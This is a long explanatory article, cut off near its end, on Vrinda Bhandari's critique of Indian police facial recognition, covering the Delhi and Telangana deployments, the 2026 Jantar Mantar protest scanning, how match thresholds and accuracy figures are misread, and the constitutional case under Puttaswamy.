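# Vrinda Bhandari on facial recognition by Indian police and government

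## Vrinda Bhandari and the systems she writes about

Vrinda Bhandari is an Indian lawyer based in New Delhi who practises before the Supreme Court and writes on privacy and state surveillance, including facial recognition. Facial recognition software turns a face image into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Police forces across India use it to look for suspects. Bhandari argues that no law authorises them to do so, and that the practice violates the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised as fundamental in its 2017 Puttaswamy judgment. The strength of her argument depends partly on how the police use the software, and their practices have changed considerably since she wrote.

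### Her practice and writings

Bhandari studied law in Bengaluru and at Oxford. According to the contributor note in Bolia and Prakash's *Technology and Analytics for Law & Justice* (2024), she is an Advocate on Record, a lawyer entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court. She has also taught at the National Law University in Delhi and consulted for the Law Commission of India. She is counsel to the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group. Much of what the public knows about police facial recognition comes from the group's records requests.

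Before she worked on surveillance, Bhandari discussed court delays and access to justice in an interview from her time at Oxford, which The Interview Portal (2018) republished. Her remarks on pending cases date it to the second half of 2013. She says she later drafted and filed a petition against the Aadhaar Act, the statute behind India's biometric identity scheme. According to The Caravan, she was also on the legal team of a petitioner who challenged the crime of defamation. The India Forum lists her as counsel for several people in the Supreme Court case over the phone spyware Pegasus.

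None of that is facial recognition litigation. When the activist S.Q. Masood challenged police use of the technology in Telangana, Manoj Reddy argued the case and the Internet Freedom Foundation helped draft the petition. The foundation's account, *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT*, does not mention Bhandari. She has contributed to the subject mainly through her writing.

For The India Forum, she has written about the grievance committees that the government set up under its 2022 rules for social media, and about reform of surveillance law. In the surveillance article she calls for a data protection statute, so it predates August 2023, when India passed one. Her main text on facial recognition is *Use of AI and technology in law enforcement*, a chapter she wrote with Anushka Jain, who had led the Internet Freedom Foundation's project on the technology. The book carries a 2024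 copyright, but DAKSH (2023), in *Book launch of "Technology and Analytics for Law and Justice"*, announced its release for 30 October 2023. Bhandari and Jain describe no event later than July 2022 and write that India has no data protection law, so the chapter is best read as an account of 2022 or early 2023.

### Verification and identification

Verification (1:1), one of the two uses of facial recognition, checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing their face with one stored record. *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* (Sinha, 2024) describes a verification app that the central government's pensions department launched in 2021. Pensioners have to show periodically that they are still alive. The app takes a pensioner's picture, compares it with their Aadhaar face record and issues a life certificate if the two match. The pensioner has given a name,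 knows about the check and wants it to succeed. Digi Yatra, the airport scheme, also uses verification.

In identification (1:many), an officer has an image of a face, such as a still from a street camera, but no name. The software compares the face with every face in a database and returns a list of candidates, each with a score for how similar the two templates are. The officer then decides which candidate, if any, is the right person. Searching a database of a million photographs takes a million comparisons, and the person in the picture may never learn of the search. Bhandari and Jain's concern about mass surveillance relates to identification.

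This distinction matters for reading the one national count Bhandari and Jain give. When they wrote, the Internet Freedom Foundation's Panoptic Tracker, a public list of government systems, listed 168. At least 43 of those, about a quarter, were for security and surveillance. Typical verification uses include attendance registers and welfare checks. Bhandari and Jain also counted at least 20 state police departments that were developing or using the technology. These figures leave out everything that police forces have launched since.

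### The national system

Most of the working systems belong to states and cities. The central government's project is the National Automated Facial Recognition System (NAFRS), called AFRS in earlier documents. The National Crime Records Bureau, the home ministry's crime data agency, invited bids for it on 28 June 2019. As Sinha describes the tender, the Bureau would host a central store of photographs at its data centre in Delhi, and every police station in the country would have remote access. The images would come from government databases on passports, prisons, policing, and women and child development, among others. Sinha found it unclear whether the store would hold only suspects and offenders or would expand to include everyone.

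Under the tender, an officer could photograph a suspect in the street and submit the picture for a search, or the system could draw on closed-circuit cameras across the country. After civil society groups objected, the government issued a revised call stating that NAFRS would neither install cameras nor connect to existing ones. But the revised call also added images and videos from crime scenes as a source, which Sinha sees as a possible contradiction. The two statements could both be true if police uploaded recordings after an offence without a live link to the camera. That would still let street footage into the system, and Bhandari and Jain describe the plan this way, with crime-scene material coming from cameras, newspapers and police raids.

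NAFRS would compare each new image against the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), the database Indian police stations use to share their records. It would thus search among people the police had already entered in their files, for whatever reason.

Its present status is unclear. Rishabh Jain (2022), in *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions*, reported for the Associated Press that the Bureau was still seeking to build the system in December 2022. In March 2024, Sinha described a tender and a revised call but did not describe a system in use.

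### Delhi

Delhi Police acquired facial recognition to trace missing children and reunite them with their families, a use the Delhi High Court authorised in *Sadhan Haldar v. NCT of Delhi*. Bhandari and Jain write that reports soon followed of officers using it in wider criminal investigations, and that the police confirmed this in reply to a request for official records under India's Right to Information (RTI) Act.

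By 2019 the police were using the software on protesters. The Indian Express found that year that they were running it on three sets of images, as The News Minute recounts in *Explained*. One held more than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people on whom the police keep a running file, and another held 2,000 terror suspects. The third, labelled "rabble-rousers and miscreants", came from footage of protests.

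After the Delhi riots of 2020, Home Minister Amit Shah told the upper house of Parliament that the system had recognised over 1,900 faces. S.N. Shrivastava, the police commissioner at the time, said at a press conference that 137 people had been identified by matching against criminal records, and that police had identified and caught over 94 accused with the help of driving licence photographs and other information. Shah's figure and the 137 need not conflict, since Shah was counting faces rather than people, but neither is a count of convictions. The use of driving licence photographs is more revealing, because if the software searched them, it was searching people whose only link to the state was a licence to drive.

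Delhi Police set out the programme in an internal order of 9 June 2022, but accounts of its scope differ. The home ministry told Parliament in 2025 that the order covers "suspected individuals or known criminals", according to The News Minute. *Smile, You're At A Protest*, a newsletter from the fact-checking outlet BOOM, gives a narrower list: missing children, unclaimed bodies and serious crime. Searching a crowd for people with police records is arguably within the order as the ministry describes it, but is outside the scope BOOM lists.

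The network behind the software grew quickly. In February 2026 Shah opened a new command centre at police headquarters, linked to district and station centres across the city. The police said that 2,100 cameras with AI functions were working at launch. They planned to add 10,000 in the first phase to a network that already included more than 15,000 older cameras. The Internet Freedom Foundation's figure of about 25,000 integrated cameras equals the sum of those two numbers, so it may include cameras that were only planned. The system detects faces, reads number plates and hand gestures, and measures crowd density.

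The number of people it can recognise is harder to establish. The News Minute collected three figures from reports in and after 2025: over 20,000 known criminals, around 300,000 records, and approximately 350,000. The figures may differ partly because they refer to different databases or because the database grew, but outsiders cannot tell who is on the list.

#### Jantar Mantar, June and July 2026

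The largest test so far came at Jantar Mantar, the capital's established protest site. In June 2026 students began gathering there over alleged paper leaks and grading irregularities in NEET-UG, the national medical school entrance exam. A group called the Cockroach Janta Party led the protests, which became a 36-day sit-in and included a march on Parliament on 20 July.

BOOM reports that the police brought a van named Ikshana, which had eight high-definition cameras on a telescopic mast, with a view in every direction, and ran live facial recognition on hardware inside the vehicle. *When State Watches Protest* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) also describes a mobile command vehicle with a camera mast pulling in behind the students. A second vehicle, DP-Drishti, took feeds from cameras around the site and showed match scores on a screen as it scanned faces. Aditya Infotech built Ikshana and DP-Drishti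 under its CP PLUS brand.

Officers on foot wore AjnaLens smart glasses from the Mumbai firm Dimension NXG. The glasses compare faces with over 10,000 profiles on the officer's phone, without a network connection. Some officers also wore consumer smart glasses. Others used Abhigyan, an app from the National Crime Records Bureau, to take fingerprints and check them against the national fingerprint database. BOOM reports that they did this to protesters and journalists they had not arrested.

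Much of the anger was about ordinary filming. Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, alleged in a petition to the Delhi High Court that police had recorded protesters continuously since 20 June from a permanent tower, including while they ate, rested and sought medical help. She also alleged that officers threatened to send the pictures to parents and universities. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta replied for the police that they routinely record protests at the site for law and order, and that protesters also film there and post the videos themselves. His reply addresses the complaint about filming better than the one about facial recognition, since a video alone does not identify the people in it.

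On 18 August the police gave the Supreme Court their own account, which Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said the system identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July, including 92 linked to more than ten cases each. They called the deployment a proportionate measure to keep order and prevent crime. They said the database holds people accused of serious offences and excludes petty matters such as traffic fines. They denied indiscriminate surveillance, saying the system does not capture or maintain profiles of everyone present.

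That denial conflates making a template of a face with keeping that template. BOOM points out that the software must make a template of a face to check whether it is on file, so it must have processed people with no record too. The police say it did not build profiles of everyone, which may well be true, but BOOM found no independent audit of the system that could confirm this.

The figure of 2,873 covers seven days of a much longer sit-in. A "criminal record" can mean an accusation without a conviction, according to the police's description of the database. Having a record is also not evidence that a person did anything at Jantar Mantar except protest. The 92 people with more than ten cases each, about 3 per cent of the total, come closest to the police's stated concern, but these numbers alone do not show that any of them posed a threat that week.

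In October 2026, Delhi police were planning to add riot vans with AI equipment and another network of facial recognition cameras, according to McConvey (2026) in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*.

### Telangana

Telangana, the southern state whose capital is Hyderabad, gave officers the technology earlier and more widely. In August 2018 its police chief announced a facial recognition tool inside TSCOP, the force's mobile app, as Business Standard reported in *Telangana police gets new tool to identify criminals*. An officer could photograph someone and compare the face with the photographs in CCTNS. According to Deccan Herald, those photographs showed offenders and wanted persons, but also missing persons and arrested people whose pictures had appeared in the media.

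Police sometimes used facial recognition on the street without suspecting a crime. During the Covid-19 pandemic, two officers in a largely Muslim neighbourhood of Hyderabad stopped a motorbike carrying Masood, the activist who later went to court, and his father-in-law. According to The Record, the two men expected to show a licence or registration card, but the officers told them to take off their masks and photographed their faces with a tablet.

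The state's election commission also tried the software at ten polling stations in local elections to verify voters' identities, which is different from a police search. Sinha dates the trial to early 2022. That looks too late, because *Why India must resist facial recognition tech*, a February 2020 opinion piece in The Sangai Express, already refers to facial recognition in Telangana's elections.

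*Voter ID Data Was Used To Build Telangana's Facial Recognition System* (Rizwan, 2025) reported a complaint that reached the state's chief electoral officer in September 2025. The complaint alleged that officials had unlawfully shared voter ID photographs with the state government, which used them to build a facial recognition system for several departments. If the allegation is correct, people who registered to vote had their photographs used for a system they had never heard of.

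Hyderabad's command centre, a 20-storey tower that cost $75 million, opened in August 2022. Officials had installed 5,000 cameras after two bombings in 2013, and by the time of Rishabh Jain's report there were nearly 700,000 in and around the city. Bhandari and Jain say the centre was planned to handle up to 600,000 camera feeds at once. The city had several hundred dedicated facial recognition cameras. Most of the others are ordinary cameras, but staff at the centre can also run facial recognition software on their footage to look for known offenders nearby.

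C.V. Anand, then the city's police commissioner, defended these practices to the Associated Press, saying, "If we need to control crime, we need to have surveillance." He said that the police delete photographs of traffic and mask offenders once the courts no longer need them. He also credited the technology with a fall in jewellery muggings from 1,033 a year to fewer than 50. That is a large drop, but a before-and-after figure from one city cannot separate the effect of facial recognition from that of ordinary cameras, extra patrol vehicles or anything else that changed in those years.

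At a Hyderabad religious festival in August 2026, police detained 116 people as suspicious, and facial recognition helped identify eight of them as having criminal records, Telangana Today (2026) reported. The other 108 were evidently detained on other grounds. The police also said nobody reported a theft during the two days. The same month, the city's police were preparing mobile command vehicles that count crowds and identify offenders by face, Farooq (2026) reported in *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*.

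Anand has since become police chief of the whole state. He launched another face-search app on 28 October 2026, according to MK's *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app* (2026). The app searches more than 980,000 photographs, according to Crow's Nest's *Telangana police launch facial recognition* (2026). The Telugu daily Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that police could now pick one criminal out of a million people in 15 seconds.

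## How a police face match is made and how it goes wrong

Police can search a million photographs in 15 seconds, but Bhandari and Jain argue that Indian forces cannot count on the search to return the right name. Events in 2026 bear this out, although most of the accuracy figures in their chapter do not measure what Bhandari and Jain think they measure.

### From camera image to named suspect

Mehrotra (2026), in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*, used police accounts to describe a live search. Four units stood at the entry and exit points of Jantar Mantar. Their cameras captured faces, some from a distance, and the software immediately compared them with police records of wanted people, absconders and history-sheeters. If it detected a wanted person, the police unit concerned received an alert. In an ordinary investigation, an officer starts with a still from a recording,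 but the software works in much the same way.

The software first has to find a face in the picture. It may miss a face that is masked or turned away from the camera, which is a false negative before any comparison takes place. Blur and poor light then distort the template it makes of the face, so two pictures of one person can look different and pictures of two strangers can look alike. The stored photograph matters as much as the new one. Bhandari and Jain give the example of a welfare system that fails to recognise someone from a ten-year-old Aadhaar photograph.

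The comparison produces a similarity score, which is not the probability that the two templates show the same person. That probability also depends on how many strangers in the file look like that person and whether the person is in the file. Bhandari and Jain call the score a "probability match score", and The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* uses similar words.

Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. No setting eliminates both, because some strangers look more alike than two photographs of the same person do.

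In an investigation, a search can return a full list of candidates even when the right person is not on it. Project Panoptic's *From investigation to conviction* describes failed searches that return 50 "potential" matches, all of them innocent people. An analyst who expects the culprit to be on the list may pick the face that looks closest, adding a human false positive to the software's errors. The analyst can also reject the right candidate. Bhandari and Jain worry mainly about false positives, because a wrongful arrest harms an innocent person and lets the culprit get away.

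A murder case from the 2020 Delhi riots shows how hard it can be to check these steps afterwards. The investigating officer told The Wire that the police had identified all the accused with image-enhancement tools and AI Vision, facial recognition software from the Indian company Innefu Labs. A defence lawyer told The Wire that the police took frames from street cameras, some showing only a side profile, and matched them against people in three private videos, and that nobody disclosed the method. A defendant who cannot see the frames, the scores or the threshold has little to challenge. Courts have given bail to 27 of the 29 accused and discharged one, but these numbers are not an error rate because bail is not a finding of mistaken identity.

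### What the accuracy figures measure

Bhandari and Jain write that Delhi Police told the High Court in an affidavit that their system had an accuracy rate of 2 per cent. The background seems to be a case reported by the Indian Express (2022), in which the court suggested in 2018 using the software to find women missing from an illegal placement agency. The police replied that it had produced only a 2 per cent match, which was "not good". This most naturally means that the software found about 2 per cent of the women. Such a hit rate depends heavily on whose photographs are in the database. If the police search for 100 missing people and the database holds two of them, even perfect software will find only 2 per cent. The figure does not mean that 98 out of 100 matches named the wrong person.

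The 2019 figure of under 1 per cent, which Bhandari and Jain take from the Ministry of Women and Child Development, probably has the same weakness, since many of the missing children may never have been in the files. The ministry also reported that the system could not accurately tell boys from girls. This is more damaging than the percentage, because a missing photograph can explain why the software failed to find a child but not why it confused a girl with a boy. Both figures describe software from 2018 and 2019, and the police have bought a good deal more software since.

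Bhandari and Jain give an accuracy rate of 86 per cent for facial recognition by the FBI, the US federal police agency. They assume that Indian police would not have better technology than the FBI, and Project Panoptic infers that Indian accuracy must be significantly lower. The comparison is weak. Project Panoptic's remark about 50 innocent candidates suggests that the 86 per cent counts searches in which the right person appeared somewhere on a long list. If so, even a successful search returned up to 49 wrong people, and the figure is not the chance that a named suspect is the right one. The FBI figure also sets no upper or lower limit for India. Police forces buy this software from companies, so a newer product in Delhi could outperform an older one in Washington, but it could also do far worse on street footage than the FBI's did on its test images.

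Delhi Police treat a similarity above 80 per cent as a positive result, and this threshold is the most useful thing the police have disclosed. According to The Indian Express, they carry out an "empirical investigation" before any legal action. They call any lower similarity a "false positive result" that needs corroboration. Delhi Police disclosed this only in mid-2022, after appeals to the Central Information Commission, which hears RTI disputes. They had refused RTI requests in 2020 and 2021, and Kolkata's police also refused one. The two forces cited commercial confidence and a complete exemption from the RTI Act.

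That misuses the term. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a score below the threshold is not a match. The practice matters more than the term, because the threshold apparently does not exclude people as it should. Anushka Jain told the newspaper that the police could keep investigating someone with a very low score, and nothing in the replies rules that out.

Bhandari and Jain conclude that a positive result has "a 20 per cent margin of error", but this does not follow from a threshold of 80. Suppose engineers compare a million pairs of photographs, each showing two different people. If ten pairs score above 80, the false positive rate is 0.001 per cent. If 10,000 pairs do, it is 1 per cent. The threshold is the same in both cases, so engineers can find the error rate only by testing the system on known faces. Bhandari and Jain note that India has no details on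 how accurate its police systems are.

Others made the same mistake at the time. National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* correctly explains that the figure is a similarity, then derives the same 20 per cent from it. The Economic Times mistook the 80 per cent for an accuracy rate, as Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* pointed out. The Indian Express presented the move from 2 per cent to 80 per cent as an improvement, though the 2 per cent is a result and the 80 per cent is a setting.

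The true error rate could be much lower or much higher than 20 per cent. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition software at a threshold of 80 per cent, and it wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with mugshots. Amazon replied that 80 per cent was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people. Companies scale their scores differently, so 80 on Rekognition may not mean the same as 80 on Delhi's system. Still, somebody in Delhi chose the 80 per cent threshold, and the police did not respond to the newspaper's repeated queries.

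### Why a low error rate can still give mostly wrong alerts

Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people at a protest, and the system flags 90 per cent of the wanted people among them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any Indian system.

| | 100 wanted people present | 10 wanted people present |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people flagged | 90 | 9 |
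| Wanted people missed | 10 | 1 |
| Other people flagged | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 64% | about 15% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. If N people pass the cameras, w of them are wanted, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are correct is dw / (dw + f(N − w)). When w is small, false alerts from the rest of the crowd far outnumber the correct ones. An officer who hears that the system is "99.9 per cent accurate" may not realise that, with ten wanted people present, about five alerts in six are wrong.

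The number of false alerts also depends on the size of the database. The 0.1 per cent is a rate per person scanned, but the software compares each person with every face in the database. To keep to that rate with 350,000 faces, the highest figure reported for Delhi, the software can make only about one false match in 350 million comparisons. With 20,000 faces, it can make one in 20 million. These figures assume, for simplicity, that the comparisons are independent. A force that keeps adding photographs without raising its threshold will get more false alerts from the same crowd. A sit-in lasting weeks can also produce more false alerts, because the same people pass the cameras repeatedly.

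Police can raise the share of correct alerts by widening the list to everyone with any kind of record, because more people in the crowd will then be on it. But a correct alert will be less useful to the officer, because most of the people correctly identified will not be wanted for anything.

### Bias in the files and in the software

False matches are unlikely to fall evenly across the population. Bhandari and Jain cite Indian research that found police data over-represents the kinds of people who usually deal with the police, and reflects old registers of "goondas" (local toughs) and heavy policing of poor areas. The way officers record crime distorts the data further. Their chapter applies this to both crime-prediction software and facial recognition.

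Facial recognition software can find only people whose photographs are in the file it searches. If two neighbourhoods have the same rate of offending but the police have photographed five times as many residents of one, cameras in a mixed crowd will pick out about five times as many people from that neighbourhood, even if the software never makes a mistake. Residents with no record may also be at greater risk of a false match if they look more like the people in the file than outsiders do. A better algorithm would reduce false matches but would not correct the imbalance in the file.

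Bhandari and Jain cite US studies in which error rates vary with race and gender as evidence of bias in the algorithms. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* adds that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests commercial algorithms, found differences in false positive rates between demographic groups. CaraComp's *Police Facial Recognition System Named a Living Man Dead* (2026), a software vendor's article, cites a much-quoted 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with error rates of 35 per cent for dark-skinned women and under 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. But that study tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, not software that matches a face to a name.

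The chapter offers little Indian evidence on algorithms. Bhandari and Jain quote an audit as finding that commercial systems "tend to be biased against minority groups", but they give no error rates from it and do not connect the products to anything the police use. The audit is a reason to test Delhi's software on Indian faces, but it does not show how well that software would perform. Their argument about the files is stronger because it does not depend on how good the algorithm is.

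### The errors of 2026

On 27 July, the day after the Jantar Mantar protest ended, Delhi police officials announced that 101 of the people they had identified at the protest were accused of murder. According to Hindustan Times' *101 murder accused among 989 identified in CJP protest* (2026), 989 of the 2,873 people identified had criminal antecedents. Three weeks later, the police told the Supreme Court that all 2,873 had criminal records.

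The breakdown the police gave the court, reproduced by the Hindi news outlet Patrika (2026), probably explains the difference. The offences it lists by name, from murder and robbery to snatching and drugs, account for exactly 989 people. The remaining 1,884 fall under other offences in the penal code and special laws. Roy reported that the police also said the system holds only people accused of serious offences. That is hard to reconcile with a breakdown that puts nearly two-thirds of the people in a catch-all category.

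According to Patrika, The Indian Express then checked official records for 205 of the people with the gravest cases. They were the 101 people accused of murder, 61 accused of rape, six accused under the child sexual offences law and 37 of the 62 accused of attempted murder. At least 25 of the 205 were in jail when the system placed them at Jantar Mantar, including one who had been in jail since July 2023. Seventeen of the 25 were accused of murder, so at least one in six of the "101 murder accused" could not have been at the protest.

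At least 25 of the 205 people, or 12 per cent, were falsely matched. There may be more, because the check could only expose a false match if the person named was in custody. Suppose a quarter of the people in the file with such serious cases were in jail that week, and false matches were equally likely to name any of these people, jailed or not. Then 25 impossible matches would imply about 100 false matches in all. If half were in jail, the estimate would drop to 50. The 12 per cent figure cannot be applied to the other 2,668 people, because the newspaper did not check their cases and they may have been less likely to be in jail.

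The cause is also uncertain. The system flagged 21 of the 25 on a single day, 25 July, which could be the result of a bad setting, a faulty batch of records or just a busy day. Some of the photographs may have been under the wrong name in the police file, in which case the software matched the face correctly but the name attached to it was another man's.

The Ludhiana case, in Punjab, came to light in September. Police there had killed two men in what Indian police call an encounter, a shoot-out with suspects. According to CaraComp's account of a report in The Tribune, officers ran photographs of the dead men through the state's facial recognition system. It identified one correctly but matched the other, 18-year-old Gurpreet Singh, to Sandeep, a man from Amritsar with a criminal record. The police accepted the match, though Sandeep was alive and out on bail. Two results are too few to estimate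 the system's overall error rate, but the case shows that officers accepted a false match even when identifying a man they had killed.

### Does an officer's check solve the problem?

Delhi Police reply that they take no action on a face match alone. Patrika reports that officers will first verify each person in the field. The police also told the Supreme Court that a special investigation team would examine only those with records of serious offences, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'*. This approach is right in principle, because a match should only ever be a lead, and it means the 25 false matches need not lead to wrongful accusations. The assurance matters more because the court has allowed the government to proceed against the 2,873, as Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports.

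The jail cases were the easiest to catch, though, because checking custody records would have removed them. The police still included those names in the total they gave the court more than three weeks after the protest. By then, officials had told the public that 101 people accused of murder were in the crowd, and checking individuals later does not undo that claim.

It is also unclear what verification involves, because the police have published no standard for it. According to The News Minute, a petition to the Supreme Court alleges that no standard operating procedure governs what follows a match. A man who was in jail on 25 July can prove where he was, but one who was at home and whose face the software confused with a protester's may have only his family's word.

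Verification works best when it uses evidence other than the face. After riots in Delhi's Jahangirpuri area in 2022, the police took accused men to a forensic laboratory, with the court's permission, and had them pose like figures in the camera footage. Deccan Herald's *Jahangirpuri riots accused's presence at site confirmed* reports that a match between the two sets of images "confirmed" that they had been there. If the police had picked a man out because he looked like someone in the footage, comparing the same features again would add little, and much less than his phone's location or a witness who knew him.

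Officers can also accept a poor match. In early 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage who looked ten years younger, a difference officers could have seen before the arrest.

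How often Delhi's officers catch such mistakes is unknown. In 2022 the police declined to say whether they had used the technology to arrest anyone, citing an RTI exemption for information that could impede an investigation. They could answer much of the criticism without naming suspects by publishing how many of the 2,873 matches officers confirmed and how many they rejected.

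## The constitutional argument: no statute and a failed proportionality test

Bhandari's main objection would apply even if the software never misidentified anyone. Bhandari and Jain argue that the police need a law before they can use facial recognition to identify people in a crowd, and that India has not passed one. They start from Puttaswamy, the 2017 case in which a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court unanimously held that the constitution protects privacy.

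The state may still restrict privacy if the restriction passes the proportionality test, which the Court set out in Puttaswamy and in the Aadhaar judgment. A law must authorise the restriction. The restriction must also pursue a legitimate aim, be a suitable way of achieving it, have no less restrictive alternative, and strike a fair balance between the aim and the right. A restriction that fails any of these steps is unconstitutional. Bhandari and Jain state the whole test but mostly apply the first step. Much of the argument on the later steps comes from petitions that other people filed in 2026.

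### Privacy in a public place

The proportionality test matters only if facial recognition restricts privacy. On 24 July 2026, the central government told the Delhi High Court that "every protest is videographed" and that it was "ironical" to claim privacy in a public space, according to Thapliyal (2026) in *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*.

That is hard to defend as a general statement of Indian law. Bhandari and Jain quote two of the opinions in Puttaswamy. Justice Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine judges, said that people do not give up their privacy by going out in public, because privacy protects dignity, which people keep wherever they are. Justice Bobde connected privacy with the freedom to think. He wrote that people find it disconcerting when someone reads over their shoulder, and so they may want privacy even in public.

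Parts of the opinions also help the government. Chandrachud accepted that a person may expect less privacy in the street than at home, and that the state may regulate more in the street. Bobde's examples of a group that keeps its privacy were people in a hotel or a cinema, where the owner controls admission, whereas anyone can walk into Jantar Mantar. Neither passage deals with facial recognition. Puttaswamy therefore establishes that protesters keep some privacy, but not how much, or which police cameras infringe it.

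Whether police need a statute to use facial recognition depends on what the software adds to a camera. A constable needs no statute to recognise a local burglar in a crowd, but an officer watching a video of the same crowd sees mostly strangers. Facial recognition can attach a name and a police record to a stranger's face, and it tries to do this for everyone who walks past the camera.

A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament's upper house from Kerala, bases a petition to the Supreme Court on this point. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026) argues that the police restrict privacy as soon as they capture and process a person's facial measurements, even momentarily. It cites *Canara Bank*, a 2004 judgment about bank records in which the Court held that people keep their privacy in information that someone else holds. By the same reasoning, a protester who lets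 everyone see her face has not agreed to let the police measure it and look her up. This seems the better view, but the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on it.

### The Cabinet Note

The Internet Freedom Foundation sent the home ministry a legal notice about NAFRS, the planned national search system. The ministry replied that the system's legal basis was a Cabinet Note from 2009, ten years before the tender. Bhandari and Jain reject this, writing that a Cabinet Note is at best a document of procedure and a record of a cabinet meeting. They add that the government can amend it at will and that it has no legal consequence.

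The Indian executive can do a great deal without a specific statute, but it cannot restrict fundamental rights that way. It may run programmes and buy equipment in any field where Parliament could legislate, and cabinet approval is a normal way to start. In *Kharak Singh* (1962), however, the Supreme Court refused to treat police regulations on watching history-sheeters as "law" because no statute stood behind them. In the Aadhaar judgment, it struck down a requirement that people link their mobile numbers to Aadhaar, which the government had imposed by circular. A Cabinet Note is a weaker legal instrument than the police regulations or the circular.

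The same objection applies to Delhi Police's internal orders. Rahim says the force's standing orders on protests contain nothing about facial recognition or biometric data. Even an order that covered both in detail would still be an internal police instruction rather than a statute.

### The Identification Act of 2022

A better candidate is the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022, which allows the police to take "measurements", including photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Section 3 covers people who have been convicted or arrested, people ordered to give security for good behaviour, and people in preventive detention. Section 5 allows a magistrate to order anyone to give measurements for an investigation. Section 4 allows the National Crime Records Bureau to store the records, process them with other crime records and share them with police forces.

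A face search compares a new image with a stored photograph, and the Act may cover only the stored photograph. If the police photographed a man when they arrested him, section 4 probably lets the Bureau keep the picture and compare it with other records. But the Act gives the police no power to measure the face of someone they have not arrested who walks past a camera. Rahim therefore argues, with support from the text, that the scanning at Jantar Mantar falls wholly outside the Act.

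NAFRS is a more mixed case. Searching with the photograph of an arrested person looks like the processing that section 4 allows. Searching with a crime-scene still of an unknown person is arguable either way. Passport photographs, which the original tender named as a source, are not measurements that the police took under the Act.

Bhandari and Jain treat the Act mainly as a danger because it may fill the databases that facial recognition systems search. They say it requires the police to keep the data for 70 years, but the period under section 4(2) is 75 years, as Particle.news' *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Response to Plea Challenging Biometric Data Law* also reports. The mistake slightly understates their case. They also leave out a safeguard that weakens their argument. If a person with no earlier conviction is released without trial, discharged or acquitted, the authorities must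 destroy the record once all legal remedies are exhausted, unless a court orders otherwise.

The courts may strike down the Act. Sahibe Alam and Saurabh Tripathi, students at Jamia university in Delhi, say that police took their photographs and fingerprints in April 2025 after a peaceful campus protest. According to Particle.news, the police booked Tripathi but did not charge Alam. The students challenged the Act in the Delhi High Court and asked for their data to be destroyed. Rahim lists a case in Alam's name and an older one by Harshit Goel as pending before the Supreme Court.

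The government's best precedent is probably *Malak Singh* (1981), in which the Supreme Court accepted that the police may keep a discreet watch on habitual and potential offenders to prevent crime. The government could present a search for people with serious records as a modern form of that watch. Rahim cites the same judgment for its limits, which include a requirement that the police record their grounds for suspecting the particular person. A list of wanted people could meet that requirement if an officer recorded a reason for each name, but scanning everyone else in the crowd to find them could not.

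Bhandari and Jain are largely right on legality, most clearly about live scanning at protests. The government maintains that its checks were legal and in the public interest, according to *Modi faces challenge over youth protest surveillance*, a Reuters story in the Kyabram Free Press, but the story mentions no statute that the government relies on. Parliament could, however, meet this objection by passing a single short act. The later steps of the proportionality test would decide whether that act was constitutional.

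### Does facial recognition reduce crime?

Preventing crime and keeping order are legitimate aims. LiveLaw (2026) reported that the Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, told the Supreme Court on 18 August that the system "only captures hardened criminals", meaning people in the national records who are accused of serious offences. Even if that were accurate, people accused of crimes also have a right to protest. The aim has to be preventing an offence, because keeping people with records away from a lawful assembly is not a legitimate aim.

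On suitability, Bhandari and Jain argue that the evidence for cameras is poor. They quote a 2007 study of cameras in the centre of Cambridge, England, in which surveys of the public showed no effect on crime but police records showed an undesirable one. The researchers suggested that the cameras may have had no real effect on crime but led people to report more of it, or the police to record more. Bhandari and Jain also say that reviews of many such studies found the effect of cameras and facial recognition inconclusive, or mixed at best. They know of no study measuring the effect of cameras on crime in any Indian state.

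Hyderabad's police commissioner credited the technology with a drop in jewellery muggings, which suggests that it reduces crime, but he had no comparison group. The Cambridge study is also weak evidence because it covers one English city centre and ordinary cameras, which may deter thieves less than cameras whose footage police can search by face. The police could test the software's effect by introducing it in randomly chosen districts first and keeping patrols and cameras the same in all districts.

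Suitability requires only a rational connection between the measure and its aim, and courts do not usually ask for proof that the measure lowers the crime rate. A detective who finds a murder suspect through a face search has shown such a connection, so NAFRS would probably pass this step.

It is less certain that facial recognition helps in policing protests, partly because of the government's defence. The police say officers verify each match in the field before they act. If so, it is hard to see how the system prevents crime in the crowd that day, unless officers watch the person in the meantime. To show that the scanning worked, the police would have to explain what they did after each alert.

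### Less intrusive ways to police a protest

Rahim argues that the police already had less intrusive means at Jantar Mantar, none of which identifies every peaceful protester. The police had barricades, entrance checks, ordinary video, a large number of officers and the Rapid Action Force, a riot unit.

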